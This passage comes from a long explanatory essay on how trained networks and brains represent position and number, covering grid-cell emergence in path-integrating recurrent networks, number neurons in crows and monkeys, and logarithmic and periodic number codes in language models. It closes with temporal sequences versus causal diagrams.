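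The code is also easy to update. If the animal takes one step forward from position 7, the first module goes from 1 to 2 and the second goes from 3 back to 0, giving (2, 0), which is position 8. Each module advances by one regardless of the other module's state or the animal's position. Dorrell and Whittington think this is why grid cells have lattices. Cells with randomly scattered fields could also give each place its own combination, but one active cell would not determine which cell should fire after a step, so the brain would have to learn a separate transition for every combination.

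Such a code is sensitive to noise because a small error in one module causes a large error in position. If the second module slips by one, from 3 to 0, position 7 becomes (1, 0), which is position 4. If the first module slips from 1 to 2, the result is (2, 3), which is position 11. If both modules miss the same step, however, the estimate is off by only one place.

An animal can guard against errors by using only part of the code's range. Suppose it has all four modules but stays within the first 12 of the 420 places. Any two of these places then differ in at least three modules. If one module is wrong, the other three still match the true position, and no other place among the 12 matches as well. In 2011 Sameet Sreenivasan and Ila Fiete proposed that real grid cells form an error-correcting code. Familiar landmarks can also correct errors that have built up along the way.

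So the same cells can cover a long range with little protection against noise, or a short range with a lot. This could suit a brain made of noisy cells. But the argument does not depend on neurons, so an artificial network that has to track its position with a limited number of units might benefit from the same code.

### Networks that developed grid-like units

Researchers began to test this in 2018 with recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can keep a running estimate. In the simplest version, the activity *g* at each step is

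*g*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*W* *g*(*t*) + *M* *v*(*t*) + *b*)

where *v* is the velocity, *W* and *M* are tables of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset and *f* is a fixed function that limits or reshapes each unit's activity. The network never receives its position after the start and has to work it out from its movements.

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) trained a network to output its *x* and *y* coordinates. Some units developed grid-like firing patterns and others fired in bands, but the grids were often square, unlike those in animals.

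Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used a larger network at the AI company DeepMind. They simulated a rat foraging in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and fed its speed and rate of turning to an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 units, which had to produce the right activity in a set of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. During training, a technique called dropout silenced a random half of the 512 units at each step to stop the network from relying too much on any one unit.

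The position estimate of Banino and colleagues' trained network was off by 16 cm on average after a 15-second walk, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. They classified 129 of the trained network's 512 units as grid-like. The spacings of these units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the previous one, which is close to the ratios in rodents. When they retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar restriction.

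The team then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent reached its goals more often than a human expert did, and it took shortcuts as soon as they opened. Silencing its most grid-like units impaired its performance more than silencing other units did. DeepMind announced that grid units had "spontaneously emerged".

Sorscher and colleagues doubted that these were grid cells. They found that the units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated rat walked beyond where a removed wall had stood, the activity usually froze, whereas real grid cells continue their pattern.

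Their own network was simpler and produced regular triangular lattices. It differed from the earlier networks in three important ways. Its units could not have negative activity, just as a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Training penalised large weights, which helped the network keep tracking its position beyond the walls. The simulated place cells in its output had centre-surround fields, like cells in the retina.

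Sorscher and colleagues tested how the output code and a ban on negative activity affect what three kinds of network learn. With broad place cells and no surround, all three learned square grids. With a surround but no ban, they learned irregular patterns. They learned hexagonal grids only with both a surround and a ban on negative activity or, in one network, on negative weights. That network did no path integration, which became important in the dispute that followed.

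### Why the surround matters

Adding three sets of waves that have the same wavelength and run at 60 degrees to one another produces a triangular lattice. Sorscher and colleagues therefore start their theory with the waves in the output code. A network that must reproduce the place cells with as little activity as possible does best to use the waves that are strongest in the place cells' shared pattern.

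A plain place cell has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) field, and its strongest component has no wave at all, only a constant level. Adding a surround means subtracting a wider Gaussian. At a distance *d* from the cell's centre, the activity is then

*T*(*d*) = *a* exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²) − *c* exp(−*d*² / 2*r*²)

where *s* is the width of the centre, *r* is the larger width of the surround, and *a* and *c* are their heights. Along one dimension, the strength of a wave with frequency *k* is proportional to

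*a* *s* exp(−*s*²*k*² / 2) − *c* *r* exp(−*r*²*k*² / 2)

The second term cancels low frequencies but hardly affects higher ones, so for some heights and widths the strongest wave has an intermediate frequency. On a flat floor this wave can run in any direction. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favours combinations of three waves 60 degrees apart, which form a triangular lattice.

This explains the lattice well, but it means the researcher sets the grid's spacing by choosing the width of the place cells.

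### The "No Free Lunch" dispute

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed the claim that path integration by itself produces grid cells in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, training procedures and output codes. They counted a network as a path integrator if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored high for hexagonal symmetry.

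Most of the networks learned to track their position. Schaeffer and colleagues report in a summary of the paper that fewer than 10% of those that did had even one possible grid unit. This percentage depends on which settings they tried, so it doesn't measure how often path integration leads to grids in general. But they concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have made grids more common.

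The output code made the biggest difference. Networks did not develop grids when they output *x* and *y* coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of plain Gaussian place cells. The code that worked was a "difference of softmaxes", in which the centre and the surround are each rescaled across all the place cells before the subtraction. Earlier papers described a simple difference of two equally high Gaussians, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the accompanying programs used softmaxes. When they trained networks on the version in the papers, no grids formed. They also tried Gaussians of different heights, and one run out of 1,086 did better than the softmax version, but two repeats with the same settings and different random starting points failed.

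Even the successful networks lacked some features of real grid cells. Each learned only one module, whose spacing depended on the width that the programmer had chosen for the simulated place cells. Real place cells vary in width and often have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position as accurately as before but no longer developed grids.

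Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory had already predicted this pattern, with grids appearing reliably under the conditions it specifies and not otherwise. According to the answer by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues took the original criticism to be about hidden fine-tuning. In their reply, they presented grids for place-cell widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas the critics had reported that 12 cm works well and 11 and 13 cm do not, and they argued that plain Gaussian place cells could produce grids with the right settings.

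Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their test of widths from 8 to 20 cm with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, and the grids were still highly sensitive to the width. They also found that the new program for Gaussian place cells produced square grids, and only with heavy dropout, a particular learning rate and a particular optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Changing any of these removed the grids without making path integration worse. In the original, simpler networks, Gaussian place cells of any width from 5 to 50 cm produced nothing more grid-like than filtered noise.

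Their main point was that Sorscher and colleagues had a theory of the output code rather than of path integration. Networks with no velocity signal can also develop grids if they have to reproduce the right kind of place cells. This criticism seems correct, and Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments support it. It's less clear that Sorscher and colleagues hid the role of the output code in their papers. The highlights of the 2023 paper mention only path integration and non-negative firing, but a short description on the same page says that outputs with a surround are essential.

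Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is a decisive objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the place cells a bigger problem, because Gaussian fields describe real place cells better than fields with a surround, and there is no evidence that the brain trains its grid cells on the special code.

The dispute also concerned how well these networks predict brain activity. Earlier researchers had reported that the networks predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity from other mice does. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how networks with so few realistic grid cells could score so highly. They found that networks whose activity had more dimensions scored higher, so the score may reflect how varied the activity is rather than how closely it resembles the brain's. They called their evidence preliminary, though other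 teams found a similar relation in studies of vision and hearing.

### What later theory settled

Path integration does matter for another feature of the code, the shared orientation of the lattices. Models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but many of these are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others. Dorrell and Whittington report that the lattices align when the models also have to path integrate. This makes sense. Identical, shifted lattices are wasteful if the only goal is a precise code, because every cell in a module then fails to distinguish the same pairs of places. But the shared lattice lets the module apply the same update everywhere.

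A mathematical version of this requirement is

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*), for every position *x*

so one table of weights *W* has to handle a given step wherever the animal is. The equation restricts the code to a small number of Fourier features, which represent a position as points on circles, one circle for each period. The example with periods 3 and 4 has the same structure.

To get several modules, a model also needs a suitable measure of accuracy. With a linear measure, the model gains by pushing apart places that it already distinguishes well. A nonlinear measure can instead score a pair of places by

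exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² / 2σ²)

This value is close to 1 when the two places have nearly the same code and close to 0 once their codes are much farther apart than σ. A model that has to keep the value low therefore spends its effort on the places it still confuses. Dorrell and Whittington compared the four combinations in a model with non-negative activity and fewer neurons than positions:

| | Without path integration | With path integration |
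|---|---|---|
| **Linear measure** | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| **Nonlinear measure** | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

If there are enough neurons to give each position its own cell, place cells are always best. The grid code therefore depends on the task and on the number of cells, which hardware could limit. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue more broadly that non-negative firing and a limited energy budget, combined with the task, explain much of what single neurons respond to, and that most other biological details matter less.

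Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution. One is their own and the other is by Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues, who had criticised the earlier networks. So the critics accept that training can produce grid cells with the right goals. However, both models use the nonlinear measure, so they are less independent than they might seem.

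Other work has produced the lattice in different ways. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports hexagonal grids in several types of recurrent network constrained to keep distances between their activity patterns proportional to distances in the environment. In *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026) found that units in their networks abruptly specialise in single waves and form modules. They present this as a step towards a general theory.

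None of these models has reproduced the conjunctive cells that push the bump of activity along in the brain. Models that use a separate weight matrix for each step leave no role for such cells. Standard recurrent networks could develop them but seem to work differently. Several teams found that these networks track position with band-like units, each of which follows movement along one direction, and that they can path integrate without their grid units. If so, the networks resemble the brain in the tuning of single units but use a different algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell say in their broader paper that trained networks learn the same attractor circuits as flies and mammals. That is hard to reconcile with their review, where they call the difference an open puzzle.

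### Bats in three dimensions

All of these results concern movement on a flat surface. Most theories of grid cells extend naturally to three dimensions, where they predict that the firing fields form a regular, densely packed lattice, like stacked oranges.

Bats are a good test because they both crawl and fly. On flat surfaces they have ordinary grid cells, but when Gily Ginosar and colleagues (2021) recorded from flying bats, the cells' firing fields did not form a regular lattice. Each cell had many fields spread through the room. Neighbouring fields tended to be a similar distance apart, like marbles in a jar, but the arrangement did not repeat. In the same year, Roddy Grieves and colleagues reported irregular fields in rats exploring a three-dimensional space, so the change isn't unique to bats or to flight.

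This is a serious problem for the idea that the lattice is the best code for tracking position. Without a lattice, a given step no longer moves activity from one cell to the same neighbour everywhere, so the simple update rule fails. Some models cover both two and three dimensions, but according to Dorrell and Whittington they fit the two-dimensional case poorly. The brain may have a special system for surfaces, or the scattered fields may follow a more general rule that produces a lattice on flat ground. The recordings are not yet enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

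### How much of the match did the researchers build in?

Image networks learn edge detectors from photographs and labels, neither of which specifies a striped filter. In networks with surround-type place cells, however, the training target already favours waves of one length, so finding that length in the units is not a discovery about navigation. The triangular shape is more informative because it also depends on non-negative activity. The shared orientation is more informative still because it appears only when the models have to path integrate.

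Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a useful test, which is whether researchers would have predicted grid cells from the networks if nobody had known about them. They think this is highly improbable. Most of their 11,000 networks could navigate without grids, which supports this view. Theorists had partly anticipated grid cells before their discovery. In 1997 Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton proposed a repeating code to fit unlimited space into a limited number of cells, although their lattice was square. They reasoned from the problem and the number of cells, without a known firing pattern to aim for.

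## Numbers in animal brains and in language models

Language models learn about numbers by predicting text, and nothing in their training target resembles a neural code. If they represent numbers as brains do, researchers did not build in that match, whereas they partly built in the match with grid cells. The comparison has a different weakness, because animals in these experiments see sets of dots while language models receive written numerals.

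### Neurons that prefer one quantity

A number neuron fires most for one quantity, such as three items, and less for quantities further from it. Andreas Nieder, a neuroscientist at the University of Tübingen, and his colleagues have recorded such cells in macaques, crows and humans.

In their standard task, an animal sees a set of dots, remembers the number briefly, and then responds only if another set has the same number. More dots usually cover more area or lie closer together, so the experimenters vary size and spacing to stop the animal from relying on these cues.

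*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compares three species that did virtually the same task. All of them confused neighbouring numbers most often, and they needed larger differences to tell large numbers apart. This is Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference a subject can detect is a constant fraction of the quantity. Telling 4 from 5 is therefore about as hard as telling 8 from 10, because the larger number is 25% greater in both pairs. Fechner's law expresses this as a logarithmic scale:

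*S* = *k* log(*I*)

where *I* is the real number, *S* is the perceived number and *k* is a constant. On this scale, the step from 4 to 5 is as long as the step from 8 to 10.

The neurons follow the same scale. A simple formula for the firing of a cell that prefers the number *p* is

*r*(*n*) = exp(−(log *n* − log *p*)² / 2*s*²)

where *s* sets the width of the tuning and is the same for every cell. If a cell that prefers 4 fires at half its top rate for 6 dots, a cell that prefers 20 does so for 30 dots. Tuning therefore widens with size. It is also lopsided on an ordinary scale, since the cell that prefers 20 also drops to half its top rate at about 13 dots, which is 7 below its preferred number rather than 10.

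Researchers have found number neurons in the frontal and parietal cortex of monkeys and in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex* (van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) adds evidence, from electrodes inside the skull, that human parietal cortex also responds selectively to number.

Unlike number neurons, some cells that respond to number have no preferred number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal cells in monkeys whose firing changed steadily as the number of items rose from 2 to 32. These cells responded within 100 milliseconds, whatever the size, density or colour of the items. Their firing behaves like a running total, and Roitman and colleagues suggest that number neurons may get their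 input from them. A recent review, *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, nevertheless concludes that number neurons fit the typical pattern of animals' judgements well.

### The crow as a test of wiring

According to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, bird and primate forebrains have evolved in parallel for over 320 million years and now have radically different architectures. Crows have no six-layered cortex, but they have a region called the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which some researchers consider the equivalent of the primate prefrontal cortex.

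The crow NCL contains number neurons whose tuning widens as the number increases and is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as in monkeys. Nieder reports that the tuning widths are also comparable. Crows and monkeys seem to process number in similar stages. One group of cells responds to the number of dots shown together, and another to the number shown one after the other. After the dots disappear, a third group holds the number in memory regardless of how it was presented. Crows can also match their actions to a number, and *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity* describes NCL cells that are selective for how many actions, from one to five, a crow is about to perform.

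The location differs, however. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* (Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder, 2018) reports hardly any number-selective cells in the hippocampus of two crows whose NCL had many.

The crows' judgements were also less precise. Nieder measures precision by the Weber fraction, the relative difference a subject needs to tell two quantities apart at a fixed threshold, so a lower value means greater precision.

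| Task | Humans | Macaques | Crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 dots shown together | Not compared | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 4 to 30 dots shown together | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| 1 to 4 dots shown one at a time | Not compared | 0.31 | 0.59 |

A fraction of 0.55 means that subjects could tell a set of 10 dots from a larger set only when the larger set had about 15 or 16. The humans saw the dots too briefly to count them, and they did no better than the monkeys. The crows' 1.42 may exaggerate the gap, because their test with large numbers used widely spaced alternatives and did not require precision. Each animal figure also comes from only two individuals.

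Crows have number neurons but no layered cortex, so number neurons don't require one. Crows are weaker evidence about hardware in general, because their neurons, like those of monkeys, are slow, noisy and dependent on energy from food. Crows and monkeys may also have inherited some of the similarity from a common ancestor, since even bees follow Weber's law when judging number.

### Do language models have a compressed number line?

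Efficient coding is a common explanation of the logarithmic scale, and it does not depend on neurons. Suppose that a system has limited capacity and devotes more of it to quantities that it meets more often. If the quantity *s* occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*s*, the capacity between *a* and *b* is proportional to

∫ (1/*s*) d*s* = log(*b*/*a*)

so the stretch from 4 to 5 gets as much as the stretch from 8 to 10. Small numbers are also more common in text, so a language model might develop the same scale without any of the brain's energy limits.

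In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a compressed number scale in six language models. Using numbers close to powers of ten, they found the direction along which each model's activity varied most. They then estimated the factor by which the gaps between successive powers of ten grew along that direction. A factor of 1 corresponds to a logarithmic scale and a factor of 10 to a linear one. The results ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, although one model hardly kept the numbers in order. When the team instead used the direction that best matched the numbers' values, the factors ranged from 1.15 to 14.87, so the measured compression depends heavily on the method.

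The written length of numbers is a simpler explanation for some of this. A number gets one digit longer each time it grows tenfold, so its length grows roughly with its logarithm. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran a control with random strings of letters. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, strings of increasing length showed nearly the same order and compression as numbers.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) handled this problem better. It measured the distances between models' internal representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Llama-3-8B reads nearly all of these numbers as single tokens, the units in which a language model receives text, such as a word, part of a word or a short string of digits. In its best layers, logarithmic distance explained 83 to 88% of the variation, while ordinary distance explained 14 to 32%. The number of digits mattered, but much less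 than size did. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

It is less clear whether the models use this scale. Cacioli asked them to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio of the quantities, as an animal's would, from 75% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89% at a ratio of 3. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio, although its internal scale was just as compressed. Cacioli then shifted Llama's activity along the direction that represents size. In an early layer, these shifts changed the answers four times as much as shifts in random directions, though the average change was only 2.8 percentage points. In the late layer with the clearest logarithmic scale, they changed the answers only 1.2 times as much as random shifts. The late layers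 could still use size in a way that shifts along a single direction don't affect.

Cacioli also counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that larger numbers appear less often, roughly as efficient coding requires. He didn't train models on text with other frequencies, so the link between the text and the scale is only a correlation. Still, the scale appeared in networks that have no metabolism, so energy limits are not necessary for it.

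### Addition on circles

Written numbers also have a structure that sets of dots lack, because the last digit repeats every ten numbers. A language model can represent this with a Fourier feature, which puts the number *a* on a circle at the coordinates

cos(2π*a* / *T*) and sin(2π*a* / *T*)

where *T* is the period. With *T* = 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. Adding the numbers means adding the angles. The sum, 432°, is one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

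One circle gives only the last digit, but several circles can give the whole answer:

| Period | Angle of 7 | Angle of 5 | Angle of the sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 18° | 43.2° | 12 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a small error would turn 12 into 11 or 13. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbours by much larger angles and can correct the error, similar to how the modules of grid cells correct errors in position.

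Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this kind of code in three mid-sized language models that added numbers from 0 to 99. Their formula for a model's activity combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

*h*(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

where *C* is a fitted table of weights. A line with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the activity. They added 100 partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

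To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum, such as 30 + 5, and replaced its activity for 30 with the helix formula's value for 7. They then measured how far the output moved towards 12. In GPT-J, the helix scored 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. This is good evidence that GPT-J's addition relies on the helix.

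In GPT-J, attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Adding the activity for the two numbers isn't enough to combine them, because the network stores sines and cosines instead of angles. The cosine of α + β, for example, is cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which involves products.

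The circles scored 6.83 without the straight line, so the line adds little. The line could separately represent approximate size while the circles supply the exact digits, but the circle with period 100 also gives the approximate size of any number below 100. The test doesn't show how far GPT-J separates approximate size from exact digits.

The helix isn't a complete account of how these models represent number. It did worse on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation than a general-purpose summary of the activity did. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic using many separate rules of thumb in specific neurons rather than a single algorithm.

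*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) extends the finding to cyclic concepts such as months. Llama uses base-10 addition even for these, though a 12-step circle might seem more natural. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 can be decoded from the model's activity starting at about layer 15, where it begins to compute the sum.

Cacioli saw no sign of periodic codes, but his test was unlikely to detect them. He planned to look for periods only if the logarithmic scale fitted badly, which it didn't. Every number he used above 10, except 15, was a multiple of ten, so nearly all of them ended in 0. The compressed line and the circles can therefore exist in the same model.

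### Peaks that a probe cannot use

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked how many systems learn the circles and what causes them to. They studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each token before further processing. They put the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period.

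Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language-trained model tested. These included Transformers (the architecture of most large language models) from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several newer recurrent networks, and older methods that give each word a fixed embedding. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than neighbouring numbers, which is enough to make the counts periodic.

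A peak therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful about remainders. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the remainder after division by *T* from each embedding. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

The networks were roughly similar in size and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Probe scores are scaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100%. At period 10, a Transformer scored 85%, meaning the probe got about 87% of last digits right. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78%. An LSTM stayed at chance, although its peak was larger than the Transformer's.

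Fu and colleagues call the shared peaks **spectral convergence** and the readable remainders **geometric convergence**. They prove that the peaks are necessary but not sufficient for readable remainders. They first group numbers by remainder, so that 7, 17 and 27 belong together at period 10. The total power at period *T* and its harmonics (the shorter periods that fit into *T* a whole number of times) depends only on how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. If that power is zero, all the averages coincide and the probe cannot separate the groups.

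This applies only to probes that rely on averages, including the logistic regression the team used. A threshold set by hand can sometimes do better. For example, if three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd numbers sit at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

To show that peaks are not sufficient, Fu and colleagues constructed an embedding with only one dimension:

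*e*(*n*) = *A* × (*n* mod *T*) + *B* × ⌊*n*/*T*⌋

At period 10, *A* multiplies the last digit and *B* multiplies the number without its last digit. With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 sit at 7, 7.001 and 7.002, and each last digit has its own tight cluster. With *B* = 100, they sit at 7, 107 and 207, and numbers with every other last digit fall between them. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so in this second case it can get no more than 10.9% of the thousand numbers right. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because *B* shifts the average of every last-digit group equally.

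The LSTM has a similar problem in many dimensions. Its groups have different averages, but the embeddings within each group vary so much in the same directions that the groups overlap.

### What makes the remainders readable

Fu and colleagues next changed the training data while keeping the Transformer the same. The peaks survived every change, but the probe's score at period 10 did not:

| Training data | κ at period 10 |
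|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers within reach of one another | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No two numbers within reach of each other | 45.0% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The words around a number and the other numbers nearby both help the network learn remainders. Number frequencies alone produce only the peaks. When the team later trained two of these networks on long addition, the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. The second network had also missed everything else that could be learned about numbers from text, so the remainders may not explain the difference.

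Architecture also mattered. Making the LSTM shallower did not help, but adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised its score at period 10 from chance to 39%. Gated DeltaNet is also recurrent, so recurrence itself does not explain the LSTM's low score.

The optimiser had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. The Transformer scored 85% with Muon and 72% with AdamW, while Mamba-2, a recurrent network, did slightly better with AdamW.

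The **tokeniser**, the program that splits text into tokens, made the most difference when networks learned only addition. When numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split them into blocks of three. The network had to compute each block of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry, and it learned nearly perfect codes for remainders with both optimisers. When numbers had up to three digits, each was a single token, and the network did not have to treat the sum as modular. The probes stayed near chance, and the peaks depended on the optimiser and the random starting point.

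### Written base or hardware?

The written base determines which periods appear, at least in networks trained only on arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on six-digit addition in three bases. Probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but they stayed at chance in base 16. The team attributes this to how addition splits into smaller problems. Addition modulo 10 splits into addition modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into addition modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2.

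Large models also learn some remainders that can't be determined from the last digit. A probe for remainders after division by 7 scored 84% in DeepSeek-V3 but remained at chance in Llama-3-8B. The base favours certain periods but doesn't limit every model to them.

A monkey looking at dots has no reason to represent last digits, so the absence of period-10 codes in number neurons is weak evidence about the effect of hardware. A fairer comparison needs a language model that counts things. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will end, so it must keep track of how many characters the line already contains.

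Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. Each feature is a pattern that a separate program extracts from the model's activity, rather than a single artificial neuron. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The ranges overlap and generally widen as the count grows, as they do in number neurons. Replacing the activity for one count with the average activity for another changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this representation of the count.

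Claude represents 150 counts along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Because the number of dimensions is limited, giving each count its own would use too many, while a single line would not separate neighbouring counts well enough. Models do not represent every ordered quantity this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested four other quantities, including bracket depth and the size of numbers, in three models. They found similar features only for quantities that a model can compute from the token itself.

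Hardware might still explain why animals' number codes are so imprecise. But noisy cells do not rule out repeating codes, since grid cells use them, and they do not prevent exact arithmetic. The people in Nieder's comparison were no better than monkeys at judging dots they had no time to count, yet people can add 7 and 5 exactly when they use numerals. The brain's codes for written arithmetic are therefore a better comparison for the circles in language models. Experiments with dots cannot show whether those codes have a period of ten.

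## Temporal sequences and cause and effect

Edges, positions and numbers describe how things are at one moment. A mind also has to represent how one event leads to another. In their 2019 exchange, Byrnes proposed the temporal sequence as the primitive for this, and Wentworth proposed the causal diagram.

Byrnes described his candidate more exactly as a high-order Markov chain, a model that predicts the next item from the last several items. A chain of order *k* stores

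*P*(next item | last *k* items)

for every run of *k* items it has met. If someone steps towards a ball and swings a leg, for example, the ball will probably fly up. A brain that has stored this sequence has at least part of the knowledge that kicks move balls. Chains can also store things that are not causal, such as the words of a song. Byrnes had trouble thinking of a causal relation that a chain could not express, provided that its items were abstract enough and its transitions could depend on context.

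He was confident that the brain uses such chains, partly because neurons could plausibly implement them and partly because people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards. A chain would explain this difficulty because it stores what comes after M but not what comes before it, so someone going backwards has to start from an earlier letter and run forwards until they reach M. But this doesn't favour chains over diagrams, because a line of arrows from A to Z has a direction too. Language models have a similar weakness. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) notes that models trained on "A is B" often fail to work out that B is A.

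### Diagrams with repeated parts

An ordinary causal diagram has a separate node for every event, so an open-ended process would need an endless drawing. Wentworth's solution was to let parts of the diagram repeat, which he called symmetry. His example was a program that calculates factorials by calling itself:

*f*(0) = 1, and *f*(*n*) = *n* × *f*(*n* − 1) for larger *n*

Each call to the program is one block of the diagram. Inside the block, arrows run from *n* to a check for whether *n* is zero, to a node for *n* − 1 and to a multiplication. The value *n* − 1 enters a second copy of the block, whose output returns to the multiplication in the first. Each copy contains another, so the full diagram is infinite, but it can be specified by describing one block and its connections. The calculation still ends because the block that receives zero outputs 1 without using the copy inside it.

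The diagram also shows what would happen if someone interfered with the calculation. If someone changed *f*(3) from 6 to 11, *f*(4) would change from 24 to 44 and *f*(5) from 120 to 220, while *f*(2) would stay the same. A list of the normal outputs (1, 1, 2, 6, 24, 120) doesn't show which outputs depend on which.

Wentworth thought that an AI should use diagrams like this as its primitive. A sequence would be a special case, a diagram in a single line, which can answer few if any questions about interference. He expected the diagrams, together with a theory of abstraction, to also cover space, time, hierarchy and analogy. He said it was still an open question how to learn them from data. He wanted a learner that prefers diagrams with short descriptions, where the only way to shorten a description is to reuse a block. Some commenters doubted that this restriction would change much, since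 repeated blocks can carry out any computation, and other patterns can be rewritten in terms of them with only a slightly longer description.

### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

A barometer illustrates the difference between temporal sequences and cause and effect, because its falling needle predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days. Low pressure always makes the needle fall, and nothing else normally does. A storm follows with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. The causal diagram has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm.

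Someone who sees the needle fall knows that the pressure is low, so the probability of a storm is 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle down learns nothing about the pressure. Causal theorists write such an intervention as do(needle falls). To work out its effect, they remove every arrow that points into the needle, fix the needle's value and leave the rest of the diagram alone. The pressure is still low with probability 0.3, so

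*P*(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

This is the same as the chance of a storm on any other day.

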